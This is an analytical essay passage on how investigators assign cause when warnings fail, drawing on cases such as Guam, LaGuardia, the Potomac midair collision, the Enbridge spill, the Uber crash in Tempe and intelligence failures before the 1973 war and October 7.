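The replay shows that the machine would have raised the alarm, but not that the alarm would have reached the cockpit. The approach controller had already passed the flight to the airport tower, so the warning would have had to go from the approach controller to the tower controller and then by radio to the crew. The NTSB judged that 64 seconds was enough for this. One reason for doubt is that a second, cruder warning system in the same room put an alert on the approach controller's screen 6 seconds before impact and kept it there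 for at least 29 seconds, and the controller didn't notice. But unlike the suppressed system, that one had no sound. The crew's response is also uncertain, because the aircraft's own ground-proximity equipment was making callouts near the end, and when the first officer called for the landing to be abandoned, the captain did not react properly. A minute's warning would have given the captain more time to recover from a slow start, so the NTSB's judgement is reasonable, but it depends on how three people would have acted, which no simulation can check.

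The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach adequately, and the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to check the captain's flying. It listed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the alarm and inadequate management of the system under contributing factors. *Boeing 747-300*, the FAA's own account of the accident, reports the contributing factor as "inhibition, due to reliability concerns", omitting the word "intentional" and the criticism of the FAA's management.

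The missing test was part of the probable cause at Fort Totten, while the suppressed alarm was only a contributing factor at Guam. A likely reason is that nobody else at Fort Totten could have caught the hazard. The second driver applied the emergency brake after rounding a curve, but too late to stop, and the controllers' screens were not designed to prevent collisions. At Guam, the pilots were responsible for keeping the aircraft at a safe height. They had a chart of minimum altitudes, and the radar alarm was a backup in case they made a mistake.

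### Seven vehicles without transponders

The most recent case is at New York's LaGuardia Airport, and the cause is still undetermined. On the night of March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway as the jet landed. Both pilots died and 39 people went to hospital. The control tower had a surveillance system, ASDE-X, that shows controllers where aircraft and vehicles are on the ground. It is supposed to alert them to an impending collision but did not.

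The truck was leading a convoy to another aircraft with an emergency. AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, an account of the April 23 preliminary report, says that none of the seven vehicles had a transponder, a device that broadcasts a vehicle's position. ASDE-X therefore had to rely on radar echoes alone, and it couldn't distinguish all seven vehicles. AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) reports that the FAA's technical center analyzed the system's data and found that the vehicles' echoes kept merging and separating near the runway, which caused "the inability to create a track of high confidence". In a replay of the recording, two radar returns appeared on the taxiway, but neither moved onto the runway in front of the jet, so the software predicted no conflict.

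The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May 2025 the FAA had urged airports with this kind of system to fit transponders to their vehicles. The NTSB had made no such recommendation, although its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said after the crash that transponders should be standard equipment. The Port Authority, which operates LaGuardia, has since decided to put them on rescue vehicles at the region's three major airports, according to Fortune (2026).

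A transponder might not have prevented the crash. Firehouse's *NTSB* reports Homendy's statement that one would have made the truck visible to ASDE-X, but there was little time for an alert to help. The controller cleared the truck to cross about 20 seconds before the collision, when the jet was roughly 130 feet above the ground. Until then the convoy had been standing well back from the runway, so there was no crossing to detect. About ten seconds later the controller, without any alert, told the truck to stop. Even a perfect alert could have come only a few seconds before that instruction.

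The instruction to stop didn't work either. A firefighter in the truck heard "stop, stop, stop" but didn't know who it was for, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *LaGuardia firefighter heard ‘stop, stop, stop’ before deadly crash*. By the time the firefighter realized it was for the truck, the truck was on the runway. It had also driven through red lights at the runway entrance, which Newsday (2026) calls the airport's version of a stop light. *NTSB Cites LaGuardia’s Runway Safety System in Collision That Killed 2 Pilots* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the lights stayed on until about three seconds before the collision, which is about when the system is designed to turn them off.

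The truck reached the edge of the runway only about three seconds before the jet hit it. If the crew had understood an order to stop even a few seconds earlier, the truck might have halted short of the runway, but the published evidence doesn't settle whether it would have.

The NTSB's investigation page, *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), labels its information preliminary and gives no probable cause. The final report should appear between March 2027 and March 2028. If the NTSB reasons as it did about Guam, it will probably treat the lack of an ASDE-X alert as a contributing factor, since the system was a backup for a controller who had already cleared the truck to cross.

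### From a faulty part to an earlier decision

In all three cases, the missing warning traces back to something people had decided or neglected long before. Metro hadn't made a test part of its routine, the FAA had chosen a setting, and LaGuardia's rescue vehicles had no transponders. The NTSB's Guam report gives more examples involving the same altitude software. After a Learjet crashed near Dulles airport in 1994, killing 12 people, investigators found that the program had the runway 700 feet from its true position. After another Learjet crashed at Houston in 1998, they found a warning height of 100 feet where the FAA's guidance called for 402. The NTSB chose these accidents because they involved this software, so they don't show how often a missed warning has such a history, but they suggest that it is common enough to look for.

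Looking for it also changes what gets repaired. Metro was due to replace the Fort Totten electronics the week of the crash. The replacement would have fixed one stretch of track and left technicians using the 1982 test everywhere else. Later that year they tested 1,482 circuits across the network and found the same kind of leak between transmitter and receiver in 82, eight of which had a leak strong enough to need correcting.

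Calling an equipment failure organizational is uninformative if the only reason is that a different decision would have prevented it. People design, buy, install and maintain every machine, so every equipment failure would meet that test.

Investigators sometimes find organizational failings and then reject them as causes. At Fort Totten, Metro had let its trackside telephone lines decay until bare wires hung near the signalling equipment, and investigators detected the faulty circuit's own signal on those lines. The NTSB found that the signal was too weak for the receiver to recognize and concluded that the lines had played no part in the accident. Metro had also postponed maintenance, including brake work, on five of the striking train's six cars, but the NTSB ruled this out as a cause because the brakes had worked normally.

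The same electrical fault can also deserve different verdicts at different times. In 2009 the NTSB had the old Rosslyn equipment tested, and it showed the same oscillation. Stored data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988, when the records began. If two trains had collided there in 1990, the electronics would have failed in much the same way, but Metro would have had no near-collisions to learn from and no better test that it had neglected to use. Investigators could still have criticized the manufacturer, since engineers knew that this type of amplifier was prone to oscillate and there is no evidence that anyone tested the equipment for the dangerous kind of oscillation. But the case for calling the collision simply an equipment failure would have been much stronger than it was in 2009.

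An organizational finding is informative if the facts could have disproved it. It should name a particular decision and show that the people responsible had reason to know of the danger and had a workable alternative that would have produced the warning in time.

Guam meets this standard fairly well. The FAA knew about Kansas City, and the replay produced the alarm. There was also a workable alternative, since the FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash by adjusting its settings, although controllers then got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. LaGuardia meets only part of the standard so far. The FAA had recommended transponders ten months earlier and airports could have fitted them, but nobody has established that an alert would have come soon enough.

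An investigator also has to decide how far back to go. The NTSB traced Metro's failure to put the 2005 test into wider use to a weak safety culture. It also found ineffective oversight by Metro's board, a regional oversight committee that lacked authority, and a federal transit agency that had no legal power to oversee safety. An investigator could go back further, to 1980, when consultants analyzed how Metro trains might collide but left out failures of the train control system's components.

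Decisions this remote may matter a great deal for preventing the next accident, but they are hard to prove as causes of the last one. Investigators can lay a wire across the rails and see whether the relay drops, but they have no comparable way to check whether the technicians would have learned about the test in the four years after Rosslyn if the federal regulator had been stronger. The NTSB's statement on Fort Totten fits this difference in the evidence, since it lists the faulty electronics and the missing test as the probable cause and the culture and oversight problems as contributing factors.

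## When is the person who received the alarm a cause?

At Fort Totten and Guam, the equipment gave nobody a useful alarm. In other accidents, the alarm works, but the person who receives it does nothing or does the wrong thing. A better response might have saved everyone, and investigators often agree that the person was a cause, but they do not always put that person first among the causes.

### An alert in the control tower

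On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The following account comes from the NTSB's full analysis, which Homendy presented to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

The helicopter was flying south along the river at low altitude. The jet was arriving from the south, and its crew had agreed to land on runway 33, which few arrivals used. The approach to that runway crossed the helicopter's route. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although the tower had enough staff that night to split the two jobs.

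About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to runway 33, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". Five airplanes were approaching in the dark, and from the helicopter they would have looked like a tight cluster of lights. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied almost at once that the traffic was in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, an arrangement called visual separation. The controller approved. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not identified the jet and was probably looking at another airplane.

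Over the next half-minute, the controller's load rose to 12 aircraft. About 26 seconds before the collision, the tower's conflict alert went off, with a sound and a flashing label on the radar display. The controller was talking with a medical helicopter 16 miles away. About six seconds after the alert began, the controller asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight, and three seconds later told them to pass behind it. Someone in the Army helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said they had the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

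The problem was what the controller said, not how quickly the controller responded. In one study that Homendy cites, experienced tower controllers took 14 to 204 seconds on average, depending on the event, to detect something abnormal. FAA rules called for a safety alert, which gives a crew the position of the other aircraft and, where feasible, an instruction such as "turn" or "climb", ending with the word "immediately". The controller instead asked whether the crew could see the jet, which did not help them find it. The NTSB thinks the controller, short of time and attention, asked the question because it took less thought.

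The controller never warned the jet's crew about the helicopter. The jet's crew could hear the controller ask the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight and tell them to pass behind it, which may have reassured the jet's crew. The jet's own collision-avoidance equipment announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact, but the pilots' training did not allow them to manoeuvre on that announcement alone. The equipment can also instruct pilots to climb or descend, but its designers had suppressed those instructions below 900 feet to avoid nuisance alarms.

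The NTSB found that a proper safety alert to either crew "could have" let them avoid the collision. Its simulations give this some support. With a newer version of the equipment on the jet, allowed to issue instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. So there was probably still time for a clear instruction to work. But a computer calculates that instruction in an instant, while the controller would have had to work it out while talking to other aircraft.

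### Why the FAA comes first

The controller's response can therefore reasonably be called a cause, and the NTSB treats it as one. But the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in its probable cause. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the route and the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation.

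The statement then names further causes. The helicopter crew did not keep clear of the jet, the overloaded tower team lost track of the situation and issued no safety alerts, and the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The statement lists the limits of the alerting equipment on both aircraft only among the contributing factors.

The layout of the route explains much of this order. A helicopter flying over the river's east bank at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a jet descending normally to runway 33. Further west the gap was smaller. The permitted errors in a helicopter's altimeter could add up to more than 100 feet. In the year or so before the accident, 49% of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route exceeded the height limit at some point. The collision happened at about 278 feet, and the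 helicopter crew probably believed they were under 200. Since height could not keep the aircraft apart, avoiding a collision depended on one crew seeing another aircraft at night.

The FAA had also been receiving warnings for years. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of airplanes 348 times. An FAA program for spotting risky operations produced 874 reports on the surrounding area in three years. The reviewers, who were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls.

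Some of the tower's controllers had seen the danger. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they formed a group that proposed, without success, moving or closing the route. They then asked for the danger areas to be marked as "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because hotspots were for movements on the ground. This organizational filtering went on for more than a decade.

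Two warning chains failed. The controller had 26 seconds to act on one warning, and the FAA had years to act on the other. Closing the route would have prevented the collision regardless of who was on duty or how the crew answered the radio. A better radio call would only have given the crews a chance to avoid it. The NTSB does not explain its ordering in these terms, but an agency meant to prevent accidents has good reason to start with the change that would protect the most flights. Homendy makes a similar point in the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), saying that the conditions for the accident "were in place long before the night of Jan. 29".

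The facts could also have disproved the finding against the FAA. It names a decision, and the close-call data and the controllers' proposals gave the agency reason to know of the danger. The FAA also had a workable alternative, since it removed that section of the route from its charts six weeks after the crash. The weakest step is the claim that a proper analysis of the data would have led the FAA to act, because the agency had already turned down people who warned it directly.

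### Seventeen hours at Marshall

The control room staff had time to act on the alarms from the pipeline spill at Marshall, Michigan. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), an oil pipeline there split open at 5:58 p.m. on July 25, 2010. The company's control room in Edmonton, Canada, received alarms within seconds, but its staff took more than 17 hours to learn that the pipe had broken. About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped into wetlands, a creek and the Kalamazoo River. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil.

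The rupture happened during a planned shutdown, when pressures fluctuate even without a leak. Within about five minutes the operator received several low-pressure alarms and a severe alarm from the leak-detection software, which compares the oil entering the pipeline with the oil leaving it. An analyst responsible for the software attributed the severe alarm to column separation, a pocket of vapour in a pipe that isn't completely full. The leak alarm then cleared, which reassured the operators. It always cleared after a shutdown because the oil had stopped flowing, but no procedure mentioned this.

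The night shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. The leak alarms returned, and the pressure beyond Marshall stayed close to zero. Company rules required operators to shut down if they could not clear a suspected column separation within ten minutes, but the shift leader used an unapproved draft procedure to continue for an hour. The operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons of oil an hour, but only 71,000 gallons had come out at the far end. The operator raised the possibility of a leak ("Or else I'm leaking") with a colleague at the terminal.

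Before trying again, a shift leader asked the analyst whether the alarm was valid. The analyst called it "false", because the software was unreliable when there was column separation. This reasoning was circular, since the alarm was part of the evidence about whether there was column separation. The on-call supervisor accepted the answer, and the crew pumped for another half-hour. Later that morning a regional manager approved a third attempt, reasoning that if the pipe had burst, somebody would have noticed and phoned. Residents had been calling 911 about the smell since the previous evening, but firefighters had searched with gas detectors and found nothing. A gas utility worker phoned the control room at 11:17 a.m., before the third restart.

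Cracks in a corroded pipe caused the rupture, not the control room, and Enbridge had known of crack-like defects in that section since a 2005 inspection. But the misreading of the alarms caused most of the spill, because the two restarts released about 683,000 gallons, 81% of the total. An investigator who asks only what caused the accident will miss this, so it helps to ask separately about the hazard and about the harm that a timely warning would have avoided.

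Even so, the NTSB did not name the analyst or any operator in its statement of probable cause. It named the cracks and the undetected release and traced both to "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge, including inadequate training of control-room staff. The company had trained its operators individually, though they worked in teams. It did not require analysts or supervisors to show they still knew their jobs, and it had let people get used to breaking the ten-minute rule.

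The rule came from an earlier case of the same mistake. During a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, staff at the same control centre blamed the alarms on column separation and instrument error and kept pumping for more than an hour, according to the NTSB's account reproduced in The Tyee (2012).

### False alarms and complacency

The Marshall staff had some reason to doubt their alarms. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports a safety expert's estimate that 99 in 100 pipeline leak alarms are false. If that is roughly right, an operator who dismisses every alarm will be correct about 99% of the time but miss every leak. Column separation had also occurred in the pipeline three times in the previous 12 months.

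However, the staff's general experience was a poor guide to this alarm. The NTSB found that leak alarms on this line were rare, and the land around Marshall was too flat for column separation to be likely. The relevant base rate was the one for this line at this location, which the operators could have checked on their screens.

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond to fewer of the real ones, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. Most people responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real. This is a bad strategy if they can't tell which alarms are real, because someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms will ignore three-quarters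 of the emergencies.

The tower at Reagan National had many false alarms. Homendy cites a 2007 study of 607 conflict alerts at air traffic facilities, which suggests that 81–87% are a nuisance. Investigators could hear the alert behind 18 of the controller's transmissions from the half-hour before the collision. One alert could last through several transmissions, so these were not 18 separate alerts, but radar replays of the final 18 minutes contain five. The alert also sounds and looks the same whether two aircraft are about to collide or are already moving apart. Wilson's (2026) NTSB presentation on human performance in the tower, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, lists desensitization as a concern.

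False alarms may lead people to ignore true ones, but the evidence from real control rooms is mixed. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined five US centres where nearly half the alerts were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore the true ones. The Reagan National controller did not ignore the alert either. If false alarms had an effect that night, they probably influenced how the controller responded, because asking whether the crew can see the other aircraft is a normal way to deal with an alert that usually signals no real danger.

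Automation complacency, almost the opposite problem, affects people who supervise a machine that usually works and therefore check it less. The classic experiment is reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to catch any fault it missed. Those whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of the missed faults, while those whose system kept switching between high and low reliability caught about 82%. The effect disappeared when volunteers had nothing to do but watch the engines. Complacency therefore results partly from how employers divide up the work, and telling people to pay attention is unlikely to cure it.

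### The operator in Tempe

The NTSB listed the human operator first among the causes of Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary, when it hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone, and the software gave no alert until a fraction of a second before impact.

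In its 2019 report on the fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Uber had also cut its test crews from two people to one, so nobody else was in the car to notice that the operator had stopped watching.

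At Reagan National the order was reversed, and the conduct of the two people explains part of the difference. The Washington controller was doing too much work, while the Tempe operator was inattentive despite being the only remaining safeguard against a system that everyone knew to be experimental. But complacency was foreseeable when one person had to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, just as confusion was foreseeable when helicopters ran under a flight path. An investigator who applied the Washington reasoning to Tempe could have listed Uber first and still included the operator's inattention as a cause.

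### Measuring the operator's share

Orderings like these are matters of judgement. Douer and Meyer (2020) propose a numerical measure, ResQu, in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*. It measures how much of what happens depends on the person once we know what the machine did.

It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

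H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Let Z be the outcome and Y the information from the machine. The person's share is then

H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

which is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, once we know Y, divided by the total uncertainty. If the machine's information lets us predict the outcome perfectly, the share is 0. If it doesn't help us at all, the share is 1.

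To work this out for the flood service, we take the outcome to be whether the forecaster recommends a warning. At the 3-metre threshold, the software raises 67 flags in 1,000 nights. Suppose the forecaster never recommends a warning without a flag, and recommends one for half of the flags.

- On a night without a flag, there is no uncertainty. On a night with one, there is 1 bit. Flags appear on 6.7% of nights, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.067 bits.
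- If we don't know about the flags, we know only that the forecaster recommends a warning on 3.35% of nights. The entropy of that is 0.212 bits.
- The forecaster's share is 0.067 / 0.212, or about 0.32.

A forecaster who forwards 60 of the 67 flags has a share of about 0.10, and one who forwards all of them has a share of 0.

The measure is useful for judging a job before anything goes wrong. If an employer describes a person as the final safeguard and the share is close to 0, the description is false in practice. The measure is much less useful for explaining a single miss. If the forecaster dismisses a true flag on a night when everything else works, that dismissal passes the but-for test, whatever the average over 1,000 nights. A high share doesn't show good judgement either, since a forecaster who tossed a coin over each flag would also score 0.32. A forecaster who approves every flag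 scores 0, even if the job was to catch the software's mistakes.

The same reasoning can apply between two people. Enbridge's operators had formal authority to stop the flow of oil, but the NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's de facto leader. Anyone who knew the analyst's verdict could have predicted fairly well what the operator and the shift leader would do next. Nobody has the data to calculate each person's share of the causation, but the operators' share was probably small, and judging it by their formal authority would be misleading.

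### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to fall on people who had little real control. She compares the human operator of a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organization behind it. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts focused on the operators' errors and paid less attention to the design of the systems they were struggling with.

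The NTSB's findings on Washington and Marshall do not fit this pattern, because the agency started with the organizations or blamed them for what their staff had done. The organizations' own behaviour fits it better. The NTSB found that Enbridge had treated control-room errors as the fault of employees rather than weaknesses in its system. After the midair collision, the FAA reassigned managers at the Reagan National tower, which Homendy says appears inconsistent with the FAA's own account of a healthy safety culture.

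Experiments on ordinary people give conflicting results. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described to participants crashes of cars controlled jointly by a person and a machine. If only one had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether person or machine. If both had, participants blamed the machine less. This supports Elish in the most important cases, since accidents in shared systems usually involve more than one failure.

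Liu and Du (2022) found the opposite in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*. Their participants also read about a crash to which a person and an automated system had both contributed, but they assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation. The details of the story evidently matter, so the claim that people always blame the nearest human is too strong. These studies also measure the reactions of people reading short descriptions, so they provide little evidence about employers and prosecutors, who may have their own reasons for choosing a culprit.

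Another reply to Elish is that some operators did neglect a clear duty. The Tempe operator's job was to watch the road, but the operator was using a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The phone is still relevant even if we call the operator a crumple zone. The Washington controller also had a clear duty, because the rules required a safety alert. The important difference is that the controller's duty was harder to carry out. The Tempe operator needed only to put the phone away, while the controller needed to notice the conflict, work out a safe instruction and deliver it within seconds while responsible for 12 aircraft.

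An investigator can judge whether the person who received the alarm was a cause by asking what other trained people would have done in their place. The answer is usually a guess, but at Marshall other people did take over. The first two shifts both accepted column separation as the explanation, which suggests that their shared training and procedures contributed to the mistake. On the third shift, an operator looked back through the pressure records, saw the sudden drop at Marshall and told the shift leader. The evidence was therefore available to anyone who checked, so Enbridge isn't responsible for all of the earlier operators' mistake. But when a shift leader asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line, the manager saw no need and agreed to a third restart.

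## How do intelligence inquiries separate missing information from unheeded warnings?

At Marshall, the control room's own records contained evidence of a burst pipe. Inquiries into surprise attacks often find that somebody in the government likewise already had the information. Investigators then have to decide whether the government knew too little to expect the attack, or knew enough and did nothing. Better sensors or more informants would address a lack of information, but a country that ignored its own analysts could still be surprised again even if it had both.

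### Four stages

Intelligence inquiries usually sort failures into four stages. Collection means gathering raw material from intercepted calls, cameras, informants and public sources. Analysts then work out what it means, somebody passes their conclusions on (dissemination), and leaders respond or don't. The stages match the links of the warning chain fairly well:

| Stage | Link in the warning chain | Example of a failure |
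|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensor and software | Nobody intercepts the order to attack |
| Analysis | Human analyst | An analyst takes the preparations for an exercise |
| Dissemination | Organization | The analyst's report stays in a colleague's inbox |
| Response | Person able to act | A commander reads the report and does nothing |

The distinction is complicated because more than one person can act on a warning. A general can order an alert, and a soldier at the border can pick up a rifle. If the general gets a clear warning and doesn't pass it on, it counts as a hit for the general and a miss for the soldier. The stages also form a loop, because leaders at the last stage decide what to collect and can switch off a sensor at the first.

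*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes the American warning specialist Cynthia Grabo: "Warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker". The study, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organization, also cites a 1992 task force of the US director of central intelligence, which found that no major warning failure of the previous fifty years had come from a simple lack of information. Hindsight slightly weakens that finding, because investigators who know what happened can nearly always find some trace of it in the files.

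### Israel in 1973 and the United States in 2001

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, found that military intelligence, known as Aman, had ample warning and ignored it until the morning of the attack. According to Hanauer and Connell, the commission traced this failure to a prevailing assumption that Israelis call the *conceptzia*, or concept. Under this assumption, Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai Peninsula until it had enough air power to support a ground offensive, and Syria would not attack without Egypt, so there would be no war for several years.

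Aman's reasoning was sound but started from a mistake about what Egypt wanted. President Sadat aimed to trap Israel in a damaging war and force it to negotiate over the Sinai, which he could do without winning. Better information about the Egyptian air force would therefore have made Aman more confident in the wrong conclusion.

At least one analyst, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, correctly thought that the Egyptian exercises along the Suez Canal were cover for an assault. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, note that the commission highlighted two reports the junior officer wrote days before the 1973 attack. According to the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, whom Hanauer and Connell cite, Aman's hierarchy let only the official view leave the organization.

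The commission traced the failure to Aman. Bruce Riedel, a former US intelligence analyst, objects that Israel's political leaders believed in the concept just as deeply. If so, the cabinet might also have disbelieved Siman-Tov's reports had it received them, and either group's disbelief may have been enough to cause the miss.

Americans often describe the attacks of September 11, 2001 as a failure to "connect the dots", because nobody put the separate pieces of information together. *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023* (Wagner, 2024) traces the metaphor to the report of the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry. Hanauer and Connell contrast this with Israel in 2023, where they argue that junior analysts did connect the dots but their leaders were unwilling to look at the result.

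### What the machines could see on October 7

On October 7, 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, broke through the border into southern Israel and took 251 hostages. The attack caused more than 1,200 deaths, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). Hanauer and Connell's figure of 1,400 dead is an early count.

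Israel had built a six-metre-high concrete wall along the border at a cost of $1.5 billion. It carried motion sensors and remote-controlled machine guns, which in theory allowed the army to station fewer soldiers there. Hamas had studied the sensors, and its fighters cut their power or destroyed them at once. The mountain at Preonzo also destroyed the sensors monitoring it, but Hamas did so deliberately.

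Working sensors would probably not have changed much. Hanauer and Connell estimate that the sensors would have given several minutes' notice. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond said afterwards that an hour would have been enough to close the roads and have every soldier outside and equipped. A few minutes might have saved some people, but the loss of the sensors does not explain the scale of the disaster.

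Signals intelligence had larger gaps. In 2021, Unit 8200, the part of Aman that intercepts communications, cut its staff on Gaza and stopped collecting there overnight and at weekends. The attack came early on a Saturday. The unit had also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios, which it considered a waste of effort, and soldiers later found such radios on dead attackers. The army also closed the unit that monitored Arabic-language social media in 2021.

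Some of the missing information would have been hard to get. Only a few Hamas leaders knew the full plan, and they passed orders in person, by courier or over hard-wired telephone lines. But the secrecy did not last through the night before the attack. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, an account of the army's inquiry into those hours, describes word spreading from dozens of fighters to hundreds by Friday evening and then to thousands of Gazans overnight. One captured fighter told interrogators about phoning home to say goodbye. Unit 8200's policy was not to track fighters that junior, so it had nobody listening for such calls.

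### What people already knew

More than a year before the attack, Israel obtained the 40-page plan that Hamas would follow almost exactly. The plan, which the Israeli army code-named "Jericho Wall", described an attack on a Jewish holiday or sabbath, in which drones would knock out cameras and communications before fighters moved on military bases and the kibbutzim, or communal villages, near the border.

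Officers briefed the heads of military intelligence and of Southern Command, the army's regional headquarters, on the plan in May 2022. In July, the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, presented it to senior commanders as the most serious threat facing the troops there. The commanders concluded that Hamas could not carry it out. Israeli intelligence expected an invasion of a few dozen fighters at most.

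Even people who think a captured plan is unrealistic can use it to list preparations to watch for. Hanauer and Connell found no sign that anyone ordered such a list. The border sentries, mostly young women doing their military service, were watching many of those preparations through their cameras. They reported that fighters were attacking mock-ups of a tank, observation posts and kibbutzim, flying drones along the fence every day, and showing that they knew where the cameras were. People came to the fence with maps and dug holes, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly.

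A sergeant in Unit 8200, whom the Israeli press calls V. or W., did compare the drills with the plan. In July 2023 the sergeant reported that elite Hamas battalions were practising twice a week to seize kibbutzim, and wrote, "This is a plan designed to start a war". The Gaza Division's intelligence officer called it a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. The sergeant raised the warning again in late September, and the officer postponed the discussion until after the festival of Sukkot. Hamas attacked on the holiday that ends the festival. The army released the officer from service in 2026.

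A postponed warning can be as useless as a rejected one. Postponing also leaves the officer with an easier conscience, because nobody has formally rejected the warning.

### The final night

About six hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that dozens of Hamas members in Gaza had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would give them reliable phones inside Israel. Hamas's rocket units were also moving suspiciously. The army's inquiry counted five warning signs that night. Officers explained each one away, mostly because similar things had happened before without an attack. They also thought Hamas might be nervous, since a leak from an Israeli cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel was considering assassinating Hamas leaders.

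Each dismissal was reasonable on its own, but the signs should have been weighed together. Suppose an attack comes on one night in 1,000, and each sign is three times as likely on the eve of an attack as on a quiet night. One sign raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.3%, so an officer who dismisses it will almost certainly be right. If the five signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, and raise the chance to about 20%.

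These figures are invented, and the assumption that the signs are independent is weak. An exercise would both activate the SIM cards and move the rockets, so all five signs may be hardly stronger evidence than one. The officers needed somebody to ask how often an exercise had produced all five.

On the night before the Hamas attack, some Israeli officers received only fragments of the intelligence. The air force commander was not briefed, and the head of military intelligence knew of the signs but took no part in the discussion. Intelligence staff also worried that a sudden alert at the border would reveal to Hamas that Israel was watching. Ynetnews reports that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, and the head of Southern Command left readiness unchanged for the 671 soldiers stationed with the Gaza Division, of whom 157 died in the fighting. The investigators concluded that an alert would probably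 have gone out if a single authority had seen all the intelligence, and that the army could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources.

Wagner cites a press report that commanders sent a few specialist counter-terrorism units south as a precaution. So the signs produced a response, but one suited to a small raid. Halevi also ordered an intelligence review that did not assume Hamas wanted calm. Hanauer and Connell know of no earlier request of that kind from a senior leader, and Halevi's came only hours before the attack.

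### How the warnings got filtered out

A warning about Gaza could fail in several ways after someone raised it. In the simplest case, it went through an informal channel. The sergeant sent warnings by email, so few people outside the immediate team saw them. A former commander of Unit 8200 said that the unit's commander on October 7 had never heard of Jericho Wall, though the unit had obtained the plan.

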